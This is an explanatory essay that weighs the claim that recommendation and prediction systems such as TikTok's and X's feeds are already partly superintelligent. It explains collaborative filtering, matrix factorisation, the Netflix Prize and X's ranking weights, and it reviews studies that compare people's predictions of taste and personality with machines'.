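# Is superintelligence already here in recommendation and prediction systems? The argument and the definitions it meets

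## What does it mean to say that superintelligence arrives by way of ordinary prediction?

Superintelligence, in the standard sense, is an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest. Most writers on artificial intelligence (AI) think it is still to come and disagree about when. A minority think it will have no single arrival date because it is coming piecemeal. In their view, part of it is already in daily use in the software that predicts what a person will watch, buy or like, such as the software behind a video feed.

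TikTok, an app that more than a billion people use each month, chooses which videos to show by predicting how each viewer will respond. According to TikTok, its software first retrieves a large number of eligible videos. For each one, it estimates how likely the viewer is to like it, share it, comment on it, finish it or skip it. It combines these probabilities into a single score and ranks the videos by it. The top ones go into the feed after the software replaces clips that are too similar and applies a few fixed rules, such as excluding videos from account holders under 16. The software then uses the viewer's response, such as watching or swiping away, to make later predictions.

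A recommendation system predicts how a person will respond to each of many items and shows the items with the best predicted response. Facebook, YouTube and TikTok all use such systems, and the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* singles out TikTok as a platform that runs almost purely on one. TikTok's system does "remarkably well" at predicting which videos will interest particular users, according to Ars Technica's *TikTok users don't have as much agency over their FYPs* (2026), an article on an audit of the feed by computer scientists at Northwestern University. The audit found that users who signalled that they did not want a certain kind of video saw less of it for a while, but it gradually returned unless they kept repeating the signal. If the system tracked tastes as well as its reputation suggests, users should not have to repeat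 themselves so often, unless what they ask for differs from what they go on to watch.

### The argument and its terms

From cases like this one, the argument runs as follows.

1. Machines already beat people at some predictions about people.
2. Beating people at cognitive tasks is what superintelligence means.
3. The number of cognitive tasks at which machines beat people grows steadily.
4. Superintelligence therefore comes by degrees, and has partly come.

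A prediction task, here, is a task whose output is a guess about something unknown, scored against what turns out to be true. Predicting whether a viewer will finish a clip is an unusually convenient example, because the answer is known within seconds. The unknown doesn't have to be in the future. Guessing from someone's phone use whether they are lonely is also a prediction task.

Superhuman means better than people at a stated task, and its meaning depends on whether the comparison is with the average adult, an expert or an organised group. A narrow system performs well in one domain and is of no use outside it. A chess engine, for example, can beat any grandmaster but can't choose a film. General capability is competence across a wide range of tasks, including ones the system's builders never had in mind. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that performs at roughly human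 level on most cognitive tasks. Superintelligence surpasses AGI in both level and range of ability. Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* describes it as a system that exceeds "the best humans across nearly all cognitive domains".

The first premise is an empirical claim, and a feed's success does not establish it. TikTok's account does not describe any test of the software against a person. A high hit rate would not be enough either, because if most viewers finish most ten-second clips, a person who guesses "finish" every time will also have a high hit rate without judging anyone's taste. To show that a recommendation system is superhuman, someone has to give people the same task and compare their errors with the system's.

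The main problem is that the second premise doesn't specify how many cognitive tasks it requires. If some tasks are enough, the conclusion follows easily, but "superintelligence" loses its standard sense. That sense requires nearly all cognitive tasks, and the first premise covers only a few of them. The argument sounds strongest when a reader accepts the premise as meaning nearly all tasks but draws the conclusion as if it meant some.

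The argument therefore needs the third premise, which both sides accept in some form. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread the standard sense of the word, saw the defeat of human players at chess as only a beginning. Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* recounts that he expected computers to become better than people at almost every cognitive task over the following decades. Bostrom and proponents of the minority view can agree on this trend, but they differ over whether systems count as superintelligent along the way or only once they reach that point.

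Machines now predict more things about people than they used to. An independent developer who took TikTok's app apart reported more than 25 AI models running on the user's phone, according to InternetUA's *TikTok використовує понад 25 моделей ШІ для стеження за поведінкою користувачів* (2026). One uses pauses in touching the screen and the phone's position to estimate when the user is falling asleep. Others try to forecast the next session so that the app can load videos in advance. But these predictions all concern one person's behaviour with one app, so having 25 of them gives a more detailed picture of that behaviour, not a wider range of abilities. It also remains an open question how many of them a human observer would make less accurately.

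### Three claims in one

People who accept the conclusion may mean quite different things by it, and evidence for one of these is often no evidence for another.

The label claim is that a system superhuman at one prediction task already deserves the name superintelligence. Whether a system is superhuman at a task can be measured by giving it and a stated group of people the same task and the same information, then comparing their errors. Accuracy figures can't settle whether it should be called superintelligent, which depends on the established definitions and what researchers, forecasters, lawmakers and companies need them for. Anyone who accepts the label claim for a video feed must also accept it for a chess engine, and probably for a pocket calculator. A defender can agree to that, but then the word no longer identifies anything that people had reason to fear or hope for.

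The accumulation claim is more modest about each system, but holds that enough narrow successes together amount to superintelligence. The test is whether the successes combine. A thousand companies may each own a program that beats people at one task, but if no program can draw on another's skill, none of them will solve a new problem that needs several of those skills at once. A single system that carried its ability over to tasks it wasn't built for would be good evidence for the claim, as would a collection of systems that could divide an unfamiliar problem among themselves. A jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, would be evidence against the claim if the low points stayed low however many high ones appeared.

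The influence claim is that predicting people well already gives machines the power that makes people fear superintelligence. Accuracy is weak evidence for this claim too. An astronomer can predict an eclipse to the second but can't affect the moon. The relevant evidence comes from experiments that change what a feed shows to some users but not others, then measure whether the two groups' purchases, moods or votes come to differ. The influence claim also doesn't need the second premise. A crude program might influence people a good deal if it reaches two billion of them, while even a brilliant predictor has no influence if nobody consults it.

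### Who has said what

Few authors hold the argument in its full form. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Tristan Harris come close to it, though both mainly make the influence claim. Harris is a former Google design ethicist who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns for changes in how technology companies treat their users.

In *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, Thompson interviewed Harari and Harris together for WIRED in October 2018. Harari defined "hacking" a human being as understanding what goes on in someone's body and mind well enough to predict what the person will do. Whoever can do that, he said, can usually also manipulate and control the person. In his view the algorithms will never be perfect and don't have to be, because "you just need to be better than the average human being". A moment earlier he had named a different test as the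 real key, whether somebody can understand you better than you understand yourself. That test is much harder to pass, because you have had a lifetime to study your own tastes and the average human being is a stranger who knows almost nothing about them. Both tests are far weaker than the standard definition of superintelligence, which compares a machine with the best people at nearly everything. When Thompson asked whether machines had reached the point he was describing, Harari deferred to Harris and said only that if they had not, they were approaching it very fast.

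Harari used a similar yardstick in an interview about his book *21 Lessons for the 21st Century*, Nautilus' *Yuval Noah Harari Is Worried About Our Souls*. Recommendations about what to study, whom to marry and whom to vote for need only be better "on average, than human beings". These are no longer prediction tasks in the strict sense, because there is no known answer to check them against. Nobody can observe the life in which the same person married someone else. Harari's main concern is what happens to people who take the advice. They find that the algorithm chooses well, and after years of following it they can no longer choose without it, much as a driver who relies on Google Maps loses the feel of the city. He thought this had already happened with films and books. On this account, the machine's power comes from people handing decisions over. Harari contrasted this with the science-fiction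 plot in which robots rebel, which he called a comforting myth.

His later statements are consistent with this. In Noema's *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview from before the 2024 US election, he called current AI systems such as ChatGPT "extremely primitive" but still worried about AI deciding who gets a loan or a job. The OECD's *Yuval Noah Harari Warns of AI Manipulation in Rights and Policy Debates* (2026), an August entry in its AI incident monitor, records a warning that advanced systems "could soon" use what they know about their users to sway public debate, including debate about rights for AI. The warning still placed this danger in the future, nearly eight years after the WIRED conversation.

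Harris has been readier to say that the moment has passed. In March 2018 he told a health conference that when someone watches YouTube "a supercomputer is playing chess with your mind" (Nusca, 2018, *It's Time for Tech Companies to Build More Humane Products*, Fortune). In the WIRED conversation he explained the comparison with the example of a viewer who sits down after lunch to watch one video and looks up three hours later. He said that Google's computers have data on what made two billion other people click on another video, so they can look further ahead than the viewer can, as IBM's chess computer Deep Blue did against the world champion Garry Kasparov. Thompson objected that chess has a winner and a loser, while YouTube might recommend something worth watching. Harris replied that it depends on the game, and that the system plays to keep people on the screen, whatever they came for.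 The comparison also overstates the machine's achievement, because Deep Blue beat the strongest player in the world, who had agreed to play, while YouTube's opponent is an ordinary viewer who may not know that there is a game.

Harris gave his most careful version of the argument on 25 June 2019, in published testimony for the US Senate Commerce Committee's hearing *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019). He said that people had worried about the day when technology would overwhelm human strengths and take their jobs, and had missed "this earlier point when technology hacks human weaknesses". He added that this is all it takes to gain control. He had learned this as a child magician. A magician can fool an astrophysicist by knowing where human attention fails, without being the cleverer of the two. The testimony clearly states the influence claim, but if anything it counts against the label claim,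 because Harris argues that control does not require a superior intellect.

The evidence he offered is weaker. Harris cited YouTube's chief product officer, Neal Mohan, for the figure that recommendations drive 70% of the site's traffic. That figure measures how people reach what they watch, not what they would have watched, or for how long, with a plainer feed. Harris made a more important point in the same testimony when he argued that behaviour can be controlled either by building AI that predicts people more accurately or by simplifying people until they are easier to predict. If the second is happening, a feed's accuracy can rise without the system getting better at anything, so rising accuracy is no longer a reliable sign of rising intelligence.

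More recently Harris has all but rejected the label. In *We Have 2 Years Before Everything Changes. We Need To Start Protesting!* (2025), an interview on the podcast The Diary Of A CEO, he called the systems behind TikTok, Twitter and Instagram "narrow, misaligned AIs", misaligned in that they pursue something other than what is good for their users. He contrasted them with AGI, which would handle "all kinds of cognitive tasks". In March 2026, on the podcast The Great Simplification, he described social media as "a little baby AI" that only picked which posts people saw and in what order, and said this had been enough to wreck democracies and produce the most anxious generation on record. He doesn't set out the evidence for these large causal claims in either interview.

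Few writers explicitly say that a feed or a recommendation system is itself superintelligent. Several writers in 2025 and 2026 have said that superintelligence is already here, but they mean something else by it. In Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), the economist Glen Weyl finds it "already all around us" in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things that no individual can. The economics writer Noah Smith, in an essay carried by Asia Times, applies the word to present-day AI in general. Interrupted Thoughts' *Dumb Skynet* (2025), a newsletter essay, is closest in spirit. It argues that everything people fear from AI is already happening. However, it treats AGI and superintelligence as moving targets with no clear definition, and bases its case on existing harms, whatever anyone calls the systems behind them.

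## How does a recommendation system predict what a person will like?

Most recommendation systems descend from collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's preferences from the recorded preferences of many other people and needs no information about the items themselves. *The Million Dollar Programming Prize* (Bell, Bennett and colleagues, 2009), an account of a film-prediction contest, points out that a system can predict that you will enjoy a film without any information about its plot, cast or genre.

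### Filling in an empty table

The data form a table with a row for each user and a column for each item. Each cell holds that user's rating of that item, or is empty if the user hasn't rated it. Here is a small invented example, with films rated from one to five stars.

| | Alien | Amélie | Jaws | Titanic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 5 | | 4 | |
| Ben | | 5 | | 4 |
| Chloe | 4 | | | 2 |
| Dev | | 4 | 2 | |

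The task is to fill in the blanks. One way is to look for similar people. Ana and Chloe both liked *Alien*, and Chloe disliked *Titanic*, so Ana's blank under *Titanic* should probably get a low number. With four people this is little better than a guess, but it becomes much more reliable with thousands of people who agree with Ana on dozens of films. Another way is to compare films. The system predicts a user's rating of a film from that user's ratings of its "neighbours", the films that tend to get similar ratings from the same viewers. Bell's team used up to 50 neighbours for each film.

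A more accurate method is matrix factorisation, which Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009), in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*, explain in detail. It gives every user and every item a short list of numbers, or vector, typically 20 to 100 numbers long. A film's numbers record how much it has of certain qualities, and a user's numbers record how much the user likes those qualities. Each user and each film also gets a single number called a bias, because some people rate everything generously and some films please nearly everybody. The prediction is then:

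*predicted rating = overall mean + user bias + film bias + (user vector · film vector)*

The dot stands for the dot product, which multiplies the first number in one vector by the first number in the other, the second by the second, and so on, then adds the results.

Suppose the mean of all ratings is 3.5 stars. A slightly harsh user has a bias of −0.2 and a slightly popular film has a bias of +0.3, so the estimate before accounting for personal taste is 3.6. The user's vector is (1.2, −0.5) and the film's is (0.8, 0.4). The user strongly likes the first quality, which the film has plenty of, so it adds 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96. The user mildly dislikes the second, which the film has some of, so it subtracts 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The dot product is therefore 0.76, and the predicted rating is 3.6 + 0.76 = 4.36 stars.

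The system derives the qualities from the ratings without being given a list of them. Some have no obvious meaning, but others do. When Koren and colleagues plotted films by the two most important numbers they had extracted from Netflix ratings, one axis ran from lowbrow comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads. The other ran from formulaic mainstream films to quirky independent ones. *Annie Hall* and *Citizen Kane* landed next to each other, and it took a third number to separate them. A film critic would recognise much of this map, even though the algorithm used only star ratings.

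### How the system finds the numbers

The system starts with arbitrary numbers and corrects them against ratings it already has. Suppose the user in the example gave the film 5 stars, so the prediction was 0.64 too low. A common procedure, stochastic gradient descent, shifts each number in the two vectors slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It multiplies the film's vector by the error and a small step size and adds the result to the user's vector, then updates the film's vector in the same way, using the user's original vector.

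With a step size of 0.1, which is larger than usual but makes the change visible, the user's vector becomes about (1.25, −0.47) and the film's about (0.88, 0.37). Both biases rise by 0.064. The prediction for this user and film rises from 4.36 to 4.65. Changing the film's numbers also changes its predicted ratings for every other user. The system repeats the correction many times over all the known ratings until the total stops falling.

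That total has two parts:

*sum over known ratings of [(actual − predicted)² + λ × (sum of the squares of the user's and film's numbers)]*

The first part is the squared error. The second is a penalty on large numbers, and the constant λ sets its strength. Without the penalty, a model that gives each user a vector of 50 numbers could fit a user's three ratings perfectly but make absurd predictions for all the other films.

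A good fit to known ratings is weak evidence that the system can predict new ones, because those ratings were used to fit it. Researchers therefore hide some of the ratings, fit the system's numbers to the rest, and check its predictions against the hidden ratings.

### The Netflix Prize

Netflix began a large version of this test in October 2006, when it offered a million dollars to the first team whose predictions were 10% more accurate than those of its own system, Cinematch. According to *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge* (Feuerverger, He and Khatri, 2012), Netflix released about 100 million ratings of 17,770 films by 480,189 users, which left 98.8% of the table empty. It withheld a further 2.8 million ratings for contestants to predict.

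The contest measured accuracy by root mean squared error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Because errors are squared, a miss of two stars adds four times as much to the total as a miss of one. Predicting each film's average rating for every user produced an error of about 1.05 stars. Cinematch's error was 0.9525 at the start of the contest. The winning team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, reached 0.8567 in July 2009, an improvement of 10.06% over Cinematch. A rival team matched that score to four decimal places but submitted its entry 20 minutes later.

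After almost three years of work by more than 50,000 contestants, the error had fallen by just under a tenth of a star. Compared with simply predicting each film's average rating, even the best system reduced the error by less than a fifth. It also succeeded as much by combining many methods as by any one insight. The entry that won a smaller prize in 2007 blended 107 sets of predictions, although Bell and colleagues say that a few well-chosen methods brought most of the gain.

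Progress was slow partly because people are inconsistent. Someone who rates the same film twice may give it different scores, and no system can predict both. Feuerverger and colleagues conclude that the winning score was probably close to the best possible with these data. If so, most of the remaining error was irreducible, meaning that even the best possible predictor would make it.

The contest also rewarded accuracy, which matters less to a business than it seems. Jannach and Bauer (2020), in *Escaping the McNamara Fallacy*, argue that a more accurate system is not necessarily a better one. A shop may correctly predict that a customer will like a product, but it gains nothing from recommending it if the customer was going to buy it anyway, and it may lose the chance to sell something else. They looked at 117 papers on recommendation from two leading AI conferences in 2018 and 2019, and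 over 92% relied entirely on tests against stored data, which can't show whether a recommendation changed anything.

### From stars to feeds

Few people rate every post they scroll past, so feeds like TikTok's predict responses instead of ratings. X, formerly Twitter, is the easiest large platform to study because it has published its code. Its first release, in 2023, made it the first major social media platform to reveal how it calculates engagement, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*. X (2026) released a newer version in May, with documentation that describes what happens each time someone opens the "For You" feed.

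The system first collects the user's recent likes, replies and other responses. It then gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from the whole platform. To search the whole platform, one neural network turns the user's history into a vector and another turns each post into a vector. The system picks the posts whose vectors have the highest dot product with the user's vector. This is the same operation as in the film example, but here it only produces a shortlist. The system also removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

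For each post on the shortlist, a larger network, a transformer of the kind that underlies chatbots, estimates the probability of each of 15 responses from the user. These include liking, replying, sharing, pausing to read, following the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The network scores each post without access to the other candidates, so a post's score doesn't depend on which others are on the list. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and sorts the posts by the total.

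On 13 August 2026, X published the weights it uses for responses to posts. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying the link to send to someone. Unwelcome responses have large negative weights, including −43.2 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. The table applies three of these weights to two invented posts.

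| Response | Weight | Post A: probability | Post A: points | Post B: probability | Post B: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 1% | 0.050 | 3% | 0.150 |
| Report | −234 | 0.005% | −0.012 | 0.01% | −0.023 |
| Total | | | 0.088 | | 0.147 |

Post B scores much higher than post A, although the user is less than half as likely to like it and twice as likely to report it. If replies had a weight of 1, post A would score higher, though the predictions would be just as accurate.

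X's code applies each weight to the predicted probability that a particular viewer will respond in a certain way, not to the number of people who have done so. A report is on average more than a thousand times less likely than a like, so it needs a huge weight to affect the total. Some readers of the code took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, and X's developers added a note the next day to correct them.

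X says that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. That is a fair description of how the network makes its predictions, but people still choose the weights and keep changing them. Mick, a user who follows each release of the code, reports in the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that by December the weight on "not interested" had gone from −43.2 to −55.72 and the weight on a like from 0.5 to 0.708. Antipov reports that, after computing the weighted sum, the system halves the score of each further post by the same author, down to a floor of a quarter, and takes 25% off the score of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. The company therefore decides which of the predicted responses are worth having, and its choices may differ from those users would make for themselves. A study covered in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats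 More, Study Finds* found that what X amplifies tends to conflict with the values its users state.

As on TikTok, a user's response shapes X's later predictions for that user. According to comments in X's code, a negative response also makes the post less likely to reach other people, mainly those who behave similarly. X therefore still uses the principle of collaborative filtering, though without a table of star ratings.

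### Does a bigger model predict better?

Since about 2024, companies have increasingly built recommendation systems the way AI companies build language models. A language model learns to predict the next word of a text. These recommendation systems, called generative recommenders, treat a person's history of clicks, views and purchases as the text and learn to predict the next event. Many of them give each item a short code in place of a name and generate the code of the item they recommend.

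Researchers hope that such systems will follow scaling laws, the regular patterns by which language models improve as they get more computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). These patterns are usually power laws, which means that each doubling in size cuts the error that scaling can remove by about the same fraction. Progress continues, but each step needs a model twice as large as the last. Older recommendation models stop improving after a certain size. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025) credits HSTU, a system from Meta, with showing that a recommender could keep improving as it grew. Since then, *OnePiece* (2025) has found similar patterns in data from a competition held by the Chinese company Tencent, and *MiniOneRec* (2025) has tested them on public data.

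The clearest commercial figures come from advertising. *Generative Recommendation for Large-Scale Advertising* (2026) reports that the revenue gain from a new system grew from 2.13% to 4.43% as the model got larger. More computing at the moment of recommendation helped about as much. The system builds each recommendation in stages and keeps a fixed number of the most promising partial candidates at every stage. Raising that number from 128 to 1,024, without enlarging the model, increased the revenue gain from 2.33% to 4.21%. These gains are valuable to a large advertising business, but revenue is an indirect measure of prediction because it also depends on prices and on which advertisements are available.

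*Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026), a case study of a model with a billion parameters in its core and trillions of recorded user actions in its training data, reports that scaling was "useful but uneven". Different recommendation tasks improved at different rates and seemed to have different ceilings, and a larger model did not automatically give better recommendations in practice. These results give little support to the argument's third premise, that machines beat people at more and more tasks, because the improvements were all in recommendation.

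### Where the advantage comes from

*Challenges and Solutions for Synthesis of Knowledge Regarding Collaborative Filtering Algorithms*, by Lowd, Godde and colleagues, describes collaborative filtering as a way of doing what a circle of friends does, but with thousands or millions of people. A friend who recommends books has read only some of those you might enjoy, and may not share your taste. The system's greatest advantage is that it can draw on the judgement of so many people, and it couldn't make predictions from one customer's ratings alone. Bell and colleagues compare it to the "wisdom of crowds", the idea that many independent opinions combined are often better than an expert's. Relying on other people's judgement doesn't make the predictions less accurate, but it does make them weaker evidence of a powerful intellect.

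The system also weighs the evidence the same way every time, so the same numbers always produce the same answer. A human adviser may be less consistent, because they are in a bad mood or remember last week's film better than the fifty before it.

These systems also calculate far faster than a person can. With 100 numbers in each vector, ranking all 17,770 films in the Netflix data for one user takes almost 1.8 million multiplications. A person doing one every ten seconds, without sleeping, would need more than six months. X's system starts from millions of posts and repeats the whole process each time a user requests the feed.

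### Where it fails

All these advantages depend on records, and collaborative filtering is weak where there are none. Engineers call this the cold start problem. If the user in the worked example had just joined, the system would have no basis for a user bias or vector, and the prediction would be the mean plus the film's bias, 3.8 stars. Every other newcomer would get the same prediction for that film. If the film were new instead, the prediction would be the mean plus the user's bias, 3.3 stars. Every other new film would get the same prediction for this user, so the system could not rank the new films.

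When few people have responded to an item, companies can use other information to predict who will like it. The music service Pandora paid trained musicians to score each song on hundreds of characteristics, so it could recommend a new song by an unknown band before any users had listened to it. The 2026 case study used descriptions of titles to improve predictions for those missing from its model's training data. X uses a cruder method and moves some posts by little-known authors up to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed, so that its system can learn from any responses.

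Changed circumstances are harder to fix, because the records exist but are out of date. Average ratings on Netflix rose noticeably from the beginning of 2004, and Feuerverger and colleagues could not establish why. Individual accounts change too, as when a fan of thrillers takes up crime dramas or another member of the household starts using the account. Koren and colleagues dealt with such drift by letting the biases and the user's vector vary over time, which made their predictions considerably more accurate. Modern companies also retrain their models repeatedly. Both remedies work only after behaviour has changed, so the system has no basis for adjusting to someone who has just lost a job or had a baby, while a friend who has heard the news can adjust at once.

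The skill also doesn't carry over to other tasks. The film vector (0.8, 0.4) is meaningful only alongside user vectors fitted from the same table. To predict whether the same users will repay a loan, someone would have to collect data on loans and fit another model. Some of the newest recommenders complicate this a little because they begin as general systems. *PLUM* (2025) describes how researchers adapted language models, already trained on other material, to choose the next video on YouTube. In that case general competence helps with a narrow task, whereas the accumulation claim needs narrow skills to contribute to general competence.

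## Do these systems know people's tastes better than other people do?

Researchers have run only a handful of contests in which people and a machine predict the same person's responses. Friends won the earliest one, but machines have won most of the others, sometimes by a small margin.

### Friends against machines

*Comparing Recommendations Made by Online Systems and Friends* (Sinha and Swearingen, 2001) describes a study in which 19 people, mostly students at Berkeley, each tried three online recommenders of either books or films. Each participant also named three friends, and each friend recommended three titles that the two had never discussed. Participants were interested in 85% of their friends' suggestions and 46% of the systems'. Counting only suggestions that were also new to them, the figures were 67% for friends and 33% for the systems.

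The set-up favoured the friends. Participants registered with false email addresses, so Amazon, one of the companies tested, had no purchase history for them. Each friend had to think of only three titles, while the systems listed between 7 and 20 on average. Participants also knew where each suggestion came from, and several said they trusted their friends more. Even so, 11 of the 19 said an online system had given them the best set overall. Seven praised the systems for suggesting things they had never heard of, whereas friends mostly reminded them of things they already meant to try.

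Recommending is also easier than predicting, because a friend can name three books you are sure to like without knowing what you would think of a hundred others. *Who predicts better?* (Krishnan, Narayanashetty and colleagues, 2008) tested prediction rather than recommendation. Active members of MovieLens, a non-commercial film site run by a research lab at the University of Minnesota, studied another member's ratings and predicted how that member had rated other films. The site's collaborative filtering software, working from the same profiles, was more accurate on average, but some of the people were more accurate than the software.

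People did best with users whose tastes were unusual. Bourgin, Abbott and Griffiths (2020), in *Recommendation as Generalization*, cite the MovieLens contest as evidence that even complete strangers can outperform a recommender when a user's profile is atypical. Software that relies on similar users would be expected to do worse here, because few users resemble someone with rare tastes. A film enthusiast may still see what someone who loves both silent comedies and slasher films is looking for. Gras, Brun and Boyer, in *Identifying Users with Atypical Preferences to Anticipate Inaccurate Recommendations*, argue that a system should identify such users in advance and either treat them differently or recommend nothing.

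*Making sense of recommendations* (Yeomans, Shah and colleagues, 2019) compared a recommender system with people at predicting which jokes someone will find funny, a task friends should excel at. In one experiment, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described in a column for Valley News, the researchers recruited 61 pairs of visitors at a Chicago museum, most of them friends or relatives. Everyone rated the same 12 jokes, then saw their partner's ratings of four and predicted the other eight. The recommender also started from four ratings, but it used a model of how ratings of different jokes are related, built from the answers of 454 people. It predicted better than the partners did. The researchers ran several more experiments with thousands of people, and in all of them the recommender predicted better than people did, whether they were strangers, friends or family.

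The algorithm's margin over people was modest. *It's No Joke*, a post that quotes Forbes on the research, gives figures for a version with 75 pairs, in which 71% of the participants had known each other for more than five years. The algorithm picked the jokes people found funniest 61% of the time, while their human partners did so 57% of the time.

Strangers did badly in a test by Bourgin and colleagues, who showed online workers between one and five items from somebody's playlist or reading list and asked them to pick out others from the same list. Of the 21 options, seven belonged to the list, seven were only of the same genre and seven were of other genres. A method that compares items with their neighbours did well, but matrix factorisation also struggled, so the result depended on which algorithm people were compared with.

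### Personality from Likes

The best-known comparison between computers and people concerns personality. In *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (2015), Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell studied 86,220 Facebook users who had answered a 100-item questionnaire about their own "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For many of these users, a Facebook friend also filled in a ten-item version about them.

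The computer had only the users' Likes, the pages and posts they had marked as liked. The researchers used LASSO regression, according to *Authentic self-expression on social media is associated with greater subjective well-being*, a later study that reused the predictions. This method discards most Likes as uninformative and gives each of the rest a weight. The researchers set the weights using some users' answers and tested them on other users.

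They measured accuracy by correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The computer's judgements had a correlation of 0.56 with the users' own answers, compared with 0.49 for friends' judgements. The computer needed 10 Likes to judge a user more accurately than a work colleague could, 70 to beat a friend or housemate, 150 for a family member and 300 for a spouse. The average user had 227 Likes, enough for the computer to beat a family member but not a spouse.

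The computer and the friends both missed most of the differences between people's answers. *Toward Psychoinformatics* explains, for an earlier study of Likes, that a correlation has to be squared to show how much of the variation two measures share, so 0.40 means only 16%. By the same calculation, the computer captured about 31% of the differences and the friends about 24%.

### What each side had to work with

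In all these contests, the machine had records of how many other people had responded, and its human rivals did not. This matters a great deal for jokes, because a partner had to judge both how funny a joke is in general and whether this person would like it, while the recommender could estimate the first from 454 people's ratings. Such ratings can help a system a good deal even if it knows nothing about the person. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, took pairs of films that the same viewer had rated differently and found that the viewer preferred the film with the higher average rating among all members 62% of the time. A fairer contest would show the human partner each joke's average rating before asking for a prediction.

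In the personality study, the friends knew more about the person but had no practice at the task. They had never learned how their impressions of people relate to questionnaire scores, whereas the researchers had fitted the computer's weights to thousands of completed questionnaires.

The human judges were also mostly amateurs. The MovieLens members were enthusiasts, and the others were friends, relatives, colleagues or passers-by. None took part in a professional role, such as bookseller, film critic or clinical psychologist. If these results make a machine superhuman, it is only on average and only compared with ordinary acquaintances working unaided.

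Another difficulty is the standard used to judge accuracy. For taste, a person's own rating is about as good a standard as possible, although it varies from one occasion to the next. A personality questionnaire records how people describe themselves, which may be wrong. Suppose a man believes he is even-tempered and his colleagues know that he isn't. Judged against his questionnaire, a colleague who describes him correctly scores lower on this trait than a computer that has learned how men with his Likes flatter themselves. Psychologists have other ways to measure personality. *Ability Tests Measure Personality, Personality Tests Measure Ability* describes studies that drew on the state of people's offices or the words they used in interviews about their lives.

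Youyou and colleagues partly met this objection by checking the judgements against other facts about the users, such as their health and whether they used drugs. The computer's trait scores predicted these facts better than the friends' scores did. For a few of these facts, the computer's scores were also more accurate predictors than those from the person's own questionnaire. This is the closest of these results to a machine knowing people better than they know themselves. However, the computer's scores were compared with five numbers from a questionnaire, not with everything people know about themselves, which includes whether they use drugs.

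### The person as a rival

Chen and colleagues made the direct comparison for films. Between March 2023 and May 2024, the MovieLens home page asked members to predict how they would rate films they had not seen. In 551 cases, involving 277 members, the member rated the film at least a day later. The researchers compared the members' guesses with the site's own predictions and with models that they trained on up to 33 million ratings and updated with all the ratings the member had given before guessing. The last column of the table shows how often each predictor ranked two films in the same order as the member's later ratings. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

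| Predictor | Correlation with later rating | Average miss, in stars | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| The member's own guess | 0.69 | 0.61 | 72% |
| All machine forecasts combined | 0.59 | 0.72 | 66% |
| Neighbouring films | 0.56 | 0.73 | 67% |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.54 | 0.73 | 64% |
| MovieLens's own prediction | 0.34 | 0.84 | 56% |
| The film's average rating | 0.25 | 0.86 | 62% |

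The members clearly did better on correlation and on the size of the error. They also clearly beat MovieLens at putting films in order, but their lead over the trained models on that measure could be due to chance, because only 77 members had rated two or more films differently. Neither the members nor any of the systems came close to the 0.86 correlation between two ratings by the same person of the same film, typically made three years apart.

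The members' advantage went beyond knowing which films are good or how generous they themselves are with stars. After the researchers subtracted both effects, the members' guesses still correlated at 0.63 with what was left of the ratings, compared with at most 0.47 for the machine forecasts. Adding a member's guess to all the machine forecasts cut the squared error by 26%, while adding the machine forecasts to the guess did not detectably improve it. The data doesn't include whether a viewer has seen the trailer or loves a director whose films they have never rated.

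The lead was largest for films with few ratings and disappeared where data were plentiful. In 238 cases, a member claimed not to have seen a film that they had already rated, typically about four years earlier. These were mostly old, popular films, and the members were heavy users of the site. The members' guesses had a correlation of 0.67 with the old ratings, compared with 0.69 to 0.73 for the machines' predictions. These cases also make it less likely that members were adjusting their ratings to match their guesses, since the ratings came first.

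The sample is small and far from typical. Members ignored 98.8% of the questions, and only 2.1% of their guesses were followed by a rating that the researchers could use. The films they rated were mainly ones they had chosen to watch, often because they expected to like them. Chen and colleagues corrected for this as far as their data allowed, and the members' lead remained. The recommenders tested were standard ones, and a newer generative recommender might have done better.

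People don't always predict their own enjoyment well. Chen and colleagues cite a 2009 experiment by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and others. Participants predicted how much they would enjoy an event more accurately from a stranger's reaction to it than from information about the event itself, though they believed the information would help more. Collaborative filtering also uses other people's reactions to predict what a person will enjoy.

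### Language models as stand-ins for individuals

A language model, unlike a recommender, can take a description of a person and predict that person's answer to almost any question, so researchers can test machines on opinions and choices as well as tastes. Market researchers and social scientists hope to replace some human respondents with these simulated people, often called digital twins.

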